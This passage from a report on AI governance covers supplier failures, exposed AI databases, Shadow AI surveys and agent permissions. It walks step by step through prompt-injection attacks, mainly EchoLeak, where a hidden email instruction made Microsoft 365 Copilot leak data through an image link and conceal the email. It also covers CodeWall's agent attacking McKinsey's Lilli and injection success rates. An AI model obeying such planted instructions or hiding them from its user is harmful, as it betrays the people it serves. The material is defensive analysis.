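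The researchers could find no security contact and had to email random people before they reported the flaws to both companies on June 30, 2025. The password stopped working within two hours, and Paradox confirmed the next evening that it had also fixed the record lookup. It promised a public security contact and a bug-bounty programme.

According to Communications of the ACM, Paradox created the test account in 2019 and said nobody had logged in since that year. Its penetration tests, which are simulated attacks meant to find weaknesses, had missed the flaw. Krebs on Security (2025) noted that Paradox had announced in February 2019 that it had passed two security audits, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. Paradox explained that it did not hold contractors to its internal standards at the time, so a buyer would have learned little about the contractors' work from the certificates. Krebs on Security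 also found, in stolen password data, that a Paradox developer had once used the same seven-digit password for accounts belonging to several other large clients. Paradox said few of the stolen passwords still worked.

This was plainly a governance failure by Paradox. It controlled the account, the danger of such a password was obvious, and deleting the account would have taken almost no effort. McDonald's couldn't delete the account, but it could have asked for a list of every account that could open applicants' records and when each was last used. An account idle for six years would have stood out. If McDonald's never asked, its supplier review failed too.

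The buyer also needs to repeat this review. Salahuddin and colleagues observe that existing supplier standards assume the buyer is acquiring software, whereas a hosted model is a live service. The furniture shop's supplier can replace the model or hire a new subcontractor a week after the shop finishes its review. The contract should require notice of such changes, and the shop should treat each notice as a reason to review the supplier again.

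### What the tests on Lilli missed

The application, search index and tools around a model need testing as well as the model itself. OWASP warns that conclusions about a model's security don't automatically apply to these other components. For example, an application might leak conversations even if its model resists jailbreaks.

The consulting firm McKinsey has an internal AI assistant called Lilli, which its staff use to discuss strategy and search the firm's research. On February 28, 2026, a security company called CodeWall had its own AI agent attack Lilli without a login. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent found public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's endpoints, 22 of which required no login.

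One of the 22 saved users' searches to a database and was vulnerable to SQL injection. Applications send commands to databases in a language called SQL, and if an application pastes a visitor's text directly into a command, the visitor can add commands of their own. Lilli's developers had handled the search terms safely, but not the names of the fields that contained them. The agent altered those names, learned a little about the command from each error message, and was reading live data after fifteen attempts.

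CodeWall said the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages and 57,000 user accounts. It also counted 728,000 files, but Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* describes these as a list of file names and quotes a person close to McKinsey who said the files themselves were "never at risk". McKinsey (2026) said its investigation found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else had accessed client data. CodeWall's and McKinsey's statements are compatible if the agent counted messages without reading many of them, though access to so many messages is a serious exposure even if nobody reads them.

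The database also held Lilli's system prompts, and the flaw allowed writing as well as reading. An attacker could have changed the advice consultants received without touching the program's code. A database can be set to record every change, so CodeWall's claim that such a change would leave no trail is too strong, but somebody has to turn that recording on and read the record.

CodeWall reported its findings on March 1. By the next day, McKinsey had closed the open endpoints, blocked public access to the documentation and taken its development environment offline.

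CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the injection flaw for more than two years. A popular scanner that CodeWall tried also missed it. The flaw is therefore weak evidence of bad governance, since the firm did test and the usual tests were inadequate. The missing logins are stronger evidence, because a simple script could have listed which of the 200 endpoints accepted requests without a login, and someone could then have decided whether each was meant to be public.

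According to Price, the attack took two hours and $20 of computing. That figure excludes the cost of developing the agent, and CodeWall hopes to sell such tests. But if a test costs anywhere near that little, even a furniture shop can afford one at every release, which makes skipping it harder to excuse.

A test result describes only how the system behaved under the test conditions, so OWASP recommends recording the model version, configuration, test data and assumed attacker alongside it. Without that record, a manager may rely on a pass from a test in which the assistant had a different prompt and no refund tool.

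### Configuration and access

Attackers can often get in through an insecure setting, without exploiting a flaw in the model or the program's code. In January 2025, the cloud security firm Wiz examined the public systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer whose R1 model had just become famous. Wiz identified about 30 of the company's web addresses and checked them for services on unusual ports, the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections. Within minutes, it found a database that required no password.

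Wiz's researchers typed a command into a browser and got a list of the tables in a DeepSeek database. One table held more than a million log entries, dating from January 6, with users' chats and secret keys in readable form. Visitors also had full control of the database's operations. Wiz says it only explored the database, and that DeepSeek promptly secured it once told. Wiz announced the exposure on Wednesday, January 29 (Fortune, 2025).

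DeepSeek's exposure resulted from a configuration failure and did not involve its model. The lapse easily meets the test for a governance failure, because requiring a password on a database is among the oldest and least expensive security controls.

Flaws like this matter as much as flaws in the model because they bypass whatever the model has learned to refuse. An attacker may have to coax customers' secrets out of a well-trained assistant a piece at a time, but can get them all at once by opening its log database. If the database is also writable, as Lilli's was, the attacker may be able to control the assistant too. The logs can be unusually sensitive. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that the app Chat & Ask AI exposed hundreds of millions of messages, including questions about suicide.

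Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes a flaw in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, whose website contained a database key that any visitor could read. The database service, Supabase, expects some of its keys to be public, which is safe as long as the owner sets rules about which rows each visitor may see. Moltbook had no such rules. According to Fortune (2026), outsiders could read thousands of private messages and over 35,000 email addresses, and could copy the keys belonging to 1.5 million agents. Moltbook needed to add the access rules, since hiding the database key would not have been a substitute.

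A login page can be equally misleading, so it is more useful to check what a stranger can see after logging in. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) reports that anyone with a Gmail account could get into the web portal of Bondu, which makes an AI toy, and that the portal contained more than 50,000 children's chat logs. A reviewer who asked only whether the portal required a login would have missed the flaw.

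Excessive access makes all of these errors worse, as the "Allow All" grant did at Vercel. The furniture shop's assistant needs only the orders of the customer it is talking to. The shop should therefore enforce this limit in ordinary software, which returns an order only if it belongs to the logged-in customer, whatever the model requests.

Suppliers of development tools share the blame when their defaults make mistakes easy. Chat & Ask AI exposed users' messages through a misconfiguration of Google Firebase, a platform for building apps. The researcher who found the flaw then tested 200 iPhone apps and found it in 103 of them, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. The owner of Chat & Ask AI reportedly fixed all its apps within hours. Since the flaw is so common and can be fixed so quickly, a safer default would probably help more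 than another warning to developers.

In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reported that the AI service 302.ai had left 17.6 million files in open storage, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. The files also included business documents, according to Abdullahi's *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (2026). Nobody had confirmed any malicious access.

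IBM (2026) studied 602 organisations that had suffered breaches. More than 20% reported a breach of AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised APIs (the connections between programs), applications or plug-ins, and cloud misconfigurations, each at 27%. The study doesn't show how many organisations had the same weaknesses but were not breached. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that a VPN company found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate, a basic kind of login check. Some of the others may check users in another way, so the share without any protection could be below 98%.

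The individual cases are also biased, because security researchers found nearly all of them by looking for simple mistakes, which are the easiest kind to find from outside. The cases show that both well-funded and small companies make such mistakes, but not what share of all losses these mistakes cause.

### Sign-off and the Grok prompt

Sign-off means a named person accepts the remaining risks and allows the release. This approver needs the authority to refuse, and preferably shouldn't have a bonus that depends on the launch date. At the furniture shop, the head of customer service can say whether the assistant is useful, but someone else should decide whether the refund tool is safe enough. The approval should cover a particular version of the system, because the approver can't sensibly accept risks that a colleague adds later.

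xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, had a review process for later changes, and somebody got around it. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt directed it to give a specific response on a political topic, according to a company statement that VentureBeat reproduced. The change affected the version of Grok that replies to users on the social network X. Its answers that week included theories about a "white genocide" in South Africa, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. xAI reported no loss of data, but the change compromised the integrity of Grok's behaviour.

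xAI reversed the change and said that it would publish Grok's system prompts. It also promised further checks on employees' changes and, according to The Decoder, a monitoring team on duty around the clock. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a bad one, provided that the published version is the one in use. It doesn't stop an employee from changing the live prompt. The better remedy is a technical lock, so that the live system accepts only a prompt that a second person has approved.

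By its own account, xAI had a rule that it did not enforce. It also had a warning from a similar incident in February, which The Decoder notes the company had blamed on a former OpenAI employee. A technical control to enforce the rule would have cost little for a company of its size, so the May incident counts as a governance failure. However, xAI's statement is the main evidence for what happened, and a company may prefer blaming one employee to admitting that many could have made the same change.

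Changes to the prompt are easy to overlook because they feel like editing text. If someone at the furniture shop adds "be generous with customers who are upset" to the prompt, the refund bill may double even though the code is the same. OWASP therefore advises organisations to track versions of the model, prompt, data sources and tools together, and to retest after changing any of them.

A sensible rule lets one person reduce the assistant's permissions immediately but requires a second person's approval to restore or extend them. For example, if the assistant starts paying out refunds at 3 a.m., whoever is on duty should be able to switch off the refund tool without waiting for a meeting.

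### The cost of approval

These steps take time, and employees can open a chatbot in a browser while they wait. A slow process may therefore push them towards Shadow AI, which nobody reviews. Speeding up the process keeps employees within it, but may lead to the approval of tools that a closer review would have rejected.

An organisation could match its scrutiny of each system to the sensitivity of the data and the permissions that the system receives, perhaps using three tiers.

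| Tier | Data | Permissions | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Public or invented | Drafts text for a person to check | A manager, the same day |
| Medium | Internal, but not personal or secret | Reads company systems | A security officer, within a week |
| High | Personal data, passwords or trade secrets | Changes records, spends money or publishes without a person's approval | Full review and sign-off by a senior owner |

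The higher of the two ratings should decide the tier. Olivia belongs in the high tier because it handles applicants' data, and Grok because it publishes to a huge audience, even if it handles nothing secret. The McHire test restaurant is harder to rate because the word "test" makes it look harmless, but its administrator account gave access to real applicants' data. The rating must be based on what a system can reach, whatever its purpose.

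An invented example shows where the benefit comes from. Staff at a large firm propose 100 AI tools a year. Without review, the expected annual loss is $200 for each of the 80 low-risk tools and $20,000 for each of the 20 high-risk tools. A full review takes 20 hours and removes 80% of a tool's expected loss, while a quick check takes one hour and removes 30%. If every tool needs a full review, the queue is so long that staff use 40% of the tools without review. They skip only 5% of quick checks.

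| Process | Reviewers' hours | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Full review for every tool | 1,200 | $216,000 |
| Quick check for every tool | 95 | $297,000 |
| Two tiers, with staff still skipping 40% of full reviews | 316 | $219,000 |
| Two tiers, with a shorter queue and staff skipping 15% | 416 | $139,000 |
| The same, but with five high-risk tools wrongly rated low | 336 | $179,000 |

Tiering alone saves reviewers time but barely changes the expected loss. The loss falls only if they use that time to shorten the queue for risky tools, so a firm that introduces tiers to cut its security staff gets none of the protection. Misjudging a quarter of the high-risk tools removes about half of the improvement, and the employees who fill in the form have an incentive to describe their tool as harmless.

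The real cases support tiering only indirectly, because they show the damage that follows when someone skips or bypasses a check but don't compare a tiered process with a uniform one. A large firm could make that comparison by introducing tiers in half of its departments. It would then need to count the unapproved tools on its network in both halves, and fully review a random sample of low-tier tools to find problems the quick checks missed. Shorter waiting times alone would be weak evidence, because approving every request would also shorten them.

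## Runtime: employees' use of AI tools

However carefully the furniture shop approves its own assistant, its staff can still use AI tools they pick themselves. Shadow AI usually takes the form of an employee pasting text, such as a customer's complaint, into an unapproved chatbot. What happens to the text depends largely on the kind of account the employee used.

### Where a pasted document goes

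Anyone can open a consumer account with a chatbot provider, while an employer buys and administers a business account. OpenAI and Google each publish separate terms for consumers, such as Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, and for businesses. The table compares these terms as they stood in 2026.

| Step | Consumer account | Business account |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | The provider receives readable text | The same |
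| Storage | ChatGPT keeps a chat until the user deletes it, then for up to 30 days; Gemini keeps it for 18 months by default | ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini let the employer set the period |
| Human review | Authorised staff and contractors may read some chats | Google needs the customer's permission |
| Training | Allowed unless the user changes a setting | Not allowed unless the customer agrees |
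| Sharing | The user can create a public link | Gemini content stays inside the organisation unless a user shares it |
| Breach | An attacker may reach the chats through the provider or the employee's login | The same, but the employer can require stronger logins |
| Court case | The provider may have to produce chats that the employer doesn't know about | The employer knows about the account and can look for relevant chats |

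The text can also reach companies the employee has never heard of. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas et al., 2026) tested 42 chatbot websites in May 2026. Many chatbots write a short title for each conversation, based on the user's first message, and use it as the page title. Advertising and analytics scripts read page titles on ordinary websites, so they collect these titles too. Twenty-one of the sites sent titles to outside trackers, and nine sent them the user's messages word for word. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked conversations in one of these ways, 11 also sent out the user's email address.

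A title such as "Reply to Maria Lopez about unpaid refund" could therefore reach an advertising company along with the employee's email address. Bekos and colleagues used free accounts and accepted the default cookie settings, so their results don't cover business accounts. OpenAI states that it doesn't share ChatGPT conversations with advertisers. Plaintiffs in recent class actions allege that trackers passed on material from conversations with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a rival chatbot.

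Deleting a chat doesn't always delete the text. If a human reviewer has read a Gemini chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a deleted chat from its storage within 30 days, but may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years if the user has allowed training. It keeps chats for up to two years if its systems flag them as breaking its rules. Both companies make exceptions for legal reasons.

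Google disconnects chats from the user's account before passing them to outside reviewers. This protects the employee more than a customer whose name and bank details appear in the chat. OpenAI and Google warn consumers not to enter confidential information, though few employees are likely to have read the warning.

Deleting the complaint does not remove its data from models already trained on it, as Anthropic notes of its own models. A model probably won't memorise a complaint that appears only once in its training data, so for a single paste the stored copy is the greater worry. *Chat First, Worry Later* (Nirschl, Glas and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, in 2023, a flaw in a software library that OpenAI used exposed some users' chat titles, names and banking details to other users.

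An employee can get some of the protection of a business account by changing the settings. If a Gemini user turns off the "Keep Activity" setting, Google stores new chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them unless the user submits feedback. But the shop can't see whether an employee has done this, whereas a business account lets it make the choice once for everyone.

### Conversations that appeared in search results

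ChatGPT users can share a conversation by sending someone a link to it. During a short experiment in 2025, OpenAI added a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable" to this feature. *ChatGPT users shocked to learn their chats were in Google search results* (David, 2025) quotes a news report that said smaller, lighter text under the box explained that the chat could then appear in search engines.

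Google indexed more than 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations, according to Fortune (2025). They reportedly included proprietary software code and evaluations of job applicants (TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls chat sharing tool after Google search privacy scare*). OpenAI at first called the label on the option that let chats appear in Google searches "sufficiently clear". On July 31 its security chief, Dane Stuckey, announced that OpenAI had removed the option, calling it a "short-lived experiment" (Malwarebytes' *OpenAI kills “short-lived experiment” where ChatGPT chats could be found on Google* (2025)). Stuckey conceded that the option had made accidental sharing too easy.

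The users ticked the box, and some presumably wanted an audience, but the design was mainly at fault. OpenAI wrote the label, could foresee that people would tick a box without reading the small print, and could have added a second screen stating that strangers would be able to find the chat. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* reports that OpenAI's website had also apparently stated at one point that shared links were not meant to appear in public search results. On the three-part test, this was a governance failure by OpenAI.

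The employers whose recruiters evaluated job applicants may also have failed, if they never told those recruiters where such material could go. The applicants had no say in any of these decisions. Three weeks later, Fortune reported that conversations with xAI's Grok were also available through Google, even though xAI had already had warning of the problem.

### The acting head of CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), protects US civilian government networks. Madhu Gottumukkala joined CISA in May 2025 and served as acting director. DHS was blocking ChatGPT for other employees, so he asked CISA's information office for special permission to use it, received it, and uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT.

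Politico first reported the story on January 27, 2026, citing four unnamed officials. None of the files was classified, but some were marked "for official use only", according to the part of Politico's article that ThreatBeat reproduced. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* reports that the uploads set off internal security alerts and a DHS review. IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* reports CISA's reply that Gottumukkala had last used ChatGPT in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception granted to some employees.

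The product did what it was designed to do, so the fault lies with the user, the agency or both. The head of a cybersecurity agency can't plausibly claim he didn't understand the marking. How much blame the agency deserves depends on what the exception allowed. CISA called the exception "short-term and limited". In a letter of February 5, Senator Grassley (2026), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked what those limits were, whether anyone had given Gottumukkala guidance, and whether anyone had tried to have OpenAI remove the documents.

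If the exception specified which documents were allowed and these were not among them, Gottumukkala broke a rule. If it set no such limits, CISA approved a tool without deciding what could go into it, which is a governance failure. In either case, the agency could have offered a business account or set a filter to block any file containing the words "for official use only", since a fixed phrase is among the easiest things for a filter to catch. The alerts came only after the documents had left the agency. The information office may have found it awkward to refuse a request from the person running the agency.

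CISA had approved the use of ChatGPT, so this wasn't strictly Shadow AI, and an employer that counts only unapproved tools would have missed it.

### How common is Shadow AI?

The best survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), which covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. More than 32,000 of them were workers, and the samples were meant to represent each country. KPMG, a consulting and accounting firm, helped fund the study, and university researchers ran it independently.

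*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, reports that 58% of employees said they regularly used AI at work. Of the employees who used AI, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools that their employer provided. About 48% had put company information, such as financial, sales or customer data, into a public tool, including some who had done so only rarely. About a third did so at least sometimes.

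Free public tools aren't always unapproved, so the 70% figure doesn't measure Shadow AI. UpGuard asked about Shadow AI more directly in the summer of 2025, when it surveyed 1,020 employees in the US and UK and 542 security leaders in a wider group of countries. According to UpGuard's *68% of Security Leaders Admit to Unauthorized AI Usage* (2025), eight in ten employees and 90% of the security leaders used unapproved AI tools. About half of employees used them regularly (SC Media).

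UpGuard sells security products, so it benefits when employers are alarmed. It also recruited the employees through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires, and people who earn money online may be keener on new tools than most workers. In a survey of about 5,000 workers the same year by 1Password, another security company, only 27% said they had used unauthorised AI tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Shadow AI*. The gap between 80% and 27% is too wide for either to serve as a general estimate.

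Salahuddin and colleagues credit the UpGuard survey with another widely repeated figure, that 38% of workers have shared confidential data with AI platforms, but this figure isn't in UpGuard's announcement and may well come from a different survey. They also cite the survey for a finding that 52% of workers had received no AI safety training, whereas in the announcement 52% is the share who knew their company's AI policy. The 48% in the academic study is higher than the 38% and better documented.

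These surveys rely on what people admit to. Gillespie and colleagues promised anonymity but still suspect their figures are too low, because people don't like to confess. The surveys also don't count losses, which IBM tries to do in its studies of breaches.

### Why employees use unapproved tools

Most employees use AI tools to get through their work faster. They mainly draft and summarise documents, write code, analyse data and answer customers, according to *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure. Some may not have chosen an AI tool, because suppliers add AI features to software the employer already has. People adopt tools faster than employers write rules, a gap called speed asymmetry, so all of this use has time to become a habit.

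Employees may use unapproved AI tools because their employer provides no approved ones or because the approved ones aren't good enough. In a survey reported by the Journal of Accountancy, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said those tools fully met their needs. Many managers tolerate the use of unapproved tools. Of the employees in the survey who used them, 57% said their direct manager knew.

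Rules are often unclear or unknown. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG study, only about two in five employees said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and almost one in five didn't know whether it did. More than half of the employees who used AI had used it at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. Nearly half worried about being left behind if they didn't use it.

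A ban doesn't remove any of these reasons. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, eight participants worked for companies that prohibited generative AI, and some used it secretly. One participant, who sometimes managed colleagues, had "turned a blind eye" to such use and expected to keep doing so. AI can spare these workers some of the extra effort that ordinary software demands, so a ban takes away more than convenience. The sample is small and unusual, but it illustrates that a rule can be much harder on some staff than on others.

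### Bans and approved alternatives

Employers usually ban AI tools after a scare. Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after finding that employees had uploaded source code to a chatbot. Several Australian hospitals banned ChatGPT after staff used patients' data to write clinical reports. A ban is quick and clear, and an employer that does not know where its data is going can reasonably impose one for a few weeks.

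The evidence that bans work over a longer period is weak. In the academic survey, 67% of employees whose organisation banned generative AI reported using AI in ways that broke the rules, such as uploading sensitive information. The figure was 56% in organisations with a policy guiding use and 33% in those with no policy.

The figures don't show that bans double the problem. The 33% is partly a product of the question, since employees can't easily break a rule that doesn't exist. Banks and hospitals may also be more likely to impose bans, and their staff handle more sensitive information. The figures do show that many people carry on despite a ban. UpGuard found that 41% of employees get around blocked applications. If that is true, blocking still stops a majority.

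Security writers often recommend an approved alternative, and the terms in the table above are a good argument for one. It helps even if employees don't always use it. If the furniture shop buys a business account and half the staff move their complaints to it, those complaints are no longer available for training, and the shop decides how long to keep them.

But some employees use public tools even when their employer provides one. In the academic survey, 70% of employees who used AI used free public tools and 42% used their employer's. These add up to 112%, so at least 12% used both, or at least two in seven of those who used their employer's tool. The survey doesn't show how many of them would have used public tools without the employer's tool. Finding out would require comparing the same staff before and after they got it.

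Employees who use approved tools give up some privacy, which employers seldom mention. An employer can't read the chats on an employee's personal account, though the provider can. A business account gives the employer more access and the provider less. Google, for example, gives administrators logs of employees' interactions with Gemini, and someone who asks the work chatbot about a medical problem or a difficult manager may not realise this.

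### Training and the blocking of sensitive text

Training is cheap and unintrusive, but its effects are uncertain. Around the start of 2024, when business versions of ChatGPT were new, Nirschl and colleagues surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work. Those whose employers had policies on generative AI, which could include awareness measures, knew more about how ChatGPT stores and processes data. Their knowledge was still low overall, and the researchers found no sign that different types of policy affected use differently.

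UpGuard goes further and claims that training increases the use of unapproved tools, because the 40% of employees who had received AI safety training used such tools most. This is only a correlation. Employers may choose heavy AI users for training, and heavy users may sign up for courses themselves. Still, someone who understands the risks could plausibly feel entitled to judge them alone. That would matter less if trained employees left the bank details out, but UpGuard doesn't address this in its announcement.

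A filter can act when training fails. Some business browsers can block prompts that break the employer's rules, and SC Media UK's *Shadow AI use creates security gaps, requiring technical enforcement* describes these browsers as an emerging layer of control. Such filters can recognise card numbers, passwords and fixed markings, but they are much worse at recognising a secret in ordinary prose, such as a paragraph about a shop the company plans to close. They also have to examine everything an employee types into a chatbot, which makes them the most intrusive of these measures. An employer can limit the intrusion by recording only what the filter blocks.

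### Finding the tools

An employer can't assess a tool that it doesn't know about. There are several ways to look, and each has a blind spot.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses | What it reveals about employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Visits to known AI sites | Phones, home networks and models that run on the computer itself | Other sites they visit, including private ones |
| Sign-on records | Outside apps linked to a work account | Accounts opened with a personal email address | App names and permissions |
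| Expense claims | Subscriptions that staff charge to the employer | Free tools | Almost nothing new |
| Scan of the computer | Installed AI tools and programs connected to AI services | Personal devices and programs that ran only briefly | Which programs they run |

Checking expense claims is the least intrusive way to detect employees' use of AI tools, but also the weakest, because only 18% of employees who use AI at work pay for access to public tools. Sign-on records are a better choice, and could have revealed the Context.ai grant at Vercel.

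In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) describe a scanner they built to find unapproved AI agents on Windows computers. Agents are harder to find than chatbots because a homemade script may never appear on a list of installed software. The scanner checks which programs connect to AI services but doesn't read any content. When it finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice to acknowledge instead of blocking the program.

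The detection method was tested on one computer with 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads, and it found every agent in most of the runs. Two simpler rules, which looked only at how programs behaved, also flagged every harmless program built to behave like an agent. An employer using such a rule could accuse an employee of secretly running AI when the employee had only automated a backup.

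The scanner detected an agent that worked intermittently in about one scan out of three. It runs every hour, so if each scan had an independent chance, eight scans in a working day would find the agent about 96% of the time:

1 − (2/3)⁸ ≈ 0.96

Real scans aren't independent, and an agent that runs for two minutes a day would usually go undetected. Canale and Soulis tested program detection but not employees' reactions, so it is still unknown whether a notice changes what people do.

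Monitoring can also damage trust. In the academic survey, 42% of employees in organisations that use AI said it had increased staff monitoring. The question was about monitoring with AI, not monitoring of who uses it, but employees may not care about the distinction. An employer that wants honest answers could begin by asking staff which tools they use and why, and promising not to punish anyone for what they say.

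### Who is to blame?

Some people treat Shadow AI as misconduct. In their view, employees agreed to protect their employer's information, and the convenience of a chatbot doesn't excuse breaking that agreement. UpGuard describes these employees as "actively bypassing corporate governance". Evidence of concealment supports this view, as 57% of employees who used AI admitted to hiding it, for example by presenting AI-generated work as their own. So does the behaviour of the security leaders in UpGuard's survey, who can't claim ignorance. People who hold this view see enforcement as the remedy. Matthias Haas of IGEL, a company that sells software for securing work computers, argues that policies work only when technical controls back them up.

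Others see employees' use of unapproved AI tools as a predictable result of employers not providing adequate ones. Security consultant Arko-Adjei (2026), in *Shadow AI Is Exposing the Same Failures Teams Have Ignored For Years*, compares it with password-sharing and unauthorised cloud storage, which also spread because the approved way of working was too slow. Arko-Adjei warns that restrictions without a usable alternative push employees towards tools that the employer can't see. Salahuddin and colleagues similarly regard data leaving the country through such tools as a structural problem, because staff don't recognise the legal consequences. In a survey by ManageEngine, which sells IT management software, 66% of employees recommended clear and practical policies and 63% recommended official tools relevant to their tasks (APMdigest).

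The second view fits the evidence about employers better. If only a third of staff say that the approved tools fully meet their needs, and managers know that staff use others, an employer can't fairly describe the result as a series of individual offences. It had the authority to provide better tools, and by 2026 it must have known about the problem. But inadequate tools explain only why someone uses an unapproved chatbot, not why they leave a customer's bank details in the text. The shop employee who photographed the screen despite having an approved tool was responsible for that choice, and so is a security chief who ignores a marking on the page.

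Employers also have a practical reason to be careful with punishment. An employee who expects to be fired for admitting that they put a document into a personal AI account will probably say nothing. Usually only the employee can delete the chat, and deleting it sooner leaves less time for a reviewer to read it or the AI company to train on it.

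## Runtime: the permissions and instructions of AI agents

An AI agent can use tools to run commands, send messages and change files itself, whereas a chatbot can only return text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent's mistakes therefore take effect immediately, as do instructions that a stranger has hidden in something it reads. The resulting harm depends largely on what the agent's owner has allowed it to access.

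### How an agent works

Suppose an employee at the furniture shop asks an agent to deal with the overnight complaints. The software around the model sends it the shop's standing instructions, the employee's request and a list of available tools. The model produces text naming a tool, here the one that opens the inbox. The software runs that tool and adds the text of the emails to everything the model has already received. The model then processes all of it and selects the next tool. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer instead of naming another tool.

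The model only writes text, and ordinary software carries out each action. That software can block an action regardless of what the model has written, for example by rejecting any refund above $50.

There is no equally firm barrier on what goes into the model. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that language models treat everything in the prompt as potential instructions. The shop's rules, the employee's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as one long text. Developers train models to prioritize the owner's instructions, but the model still has to infer from wording and position which sentences are instructions. Everyday language lacks the strict grammar of a database language, which lets a program keep a visitor's text separate from the command. That grammar is why McKinsey could reliably fix the SQL injection flaw in Lilli.

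In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction in an email, web page or document and waits for an agent to read it during a legitimate task. If the model follows the instruction, the agent acts for the attacker with its owner's permissions. The attacker needs no password and may need only an employee's email address.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at the firm Aim Security found that they could extract confidential data from it by sending an employee a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

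According to Reddy and Gujral, the attack got past several safeguards. The email read like an ordinary business message, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot about an internal matter, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own documents. The hidden instructions made it put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. Copilot normally removed outside links but missed a less common way of writing them. Displaying the answer triggered a request for the image, which sent the address, and the details in it, over the internet. Microsoft allowed images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address.

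The employee only had to ask Copilot a question, as in normal use, without clicking on anything. The email also contained an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen a broken image at most.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on June 11. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft called the flaw critical and told customers they didn't need to do anything. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. EchoLeak shows that such a theft was possible, but Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

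Copilot's customers were not at fault for the flaw, because they could not repair Microsoft's filters. They did control which files each employee could open, and an attacker could reach only what that employee could. Microsoft, however, knew about prompt injection, since it had built a filter against it. A careful review of the approved list might well have caught the trusted service that fetches any address, which is an old weakness in web security. Microsoft is harder to blame for a filter that missed one well-disguised email.

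Copilot remained vulnerable after the EchoLeak fix. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) describes another flaw that let an attacker obtain information through injected commands. It was less severe than EchoLeak, at 7.1 out of 10, and required some action by the user.

### How well current models resist injection

Current models resist most indirect prompt injections, but none resists all of them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and also met a test of concealment. Participants succeeded 8,648 times (about 3.2% of attempts). Success rates ranged from 0.5% against the most resistant model to 8.5% against the least resistant.

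Participants could see the whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't, so these rates may be higher than they would be under ordinary conditions. But attacks that beat the most resistant models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. An attacker can therefore develop a method against a resistant model and reuse it on less resistant ones.

A low success rate per attempt is less reassuring when an attacker can keep trying. At 0.5% per attempt, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed about 63% of the time, though real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat summarised tests from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model's behaviour and risks. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts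 succeeded 78.6% of the time. Independent attempts would have passed that figure by the eighth, so some test situations must have been much harder to attack than others. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. A buyer who saw only the coding result would underestimate the risk of an agent that browses the web.

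In June 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its newer models, Claude Mythos 5, had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. OpenAI's August figures show that indirect attacks are much harder to stop than direct ones, in which the user types the instruction. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. These rates come from OpenAI's test environments, and the chance of a breach at a particular company could be higher or lower.

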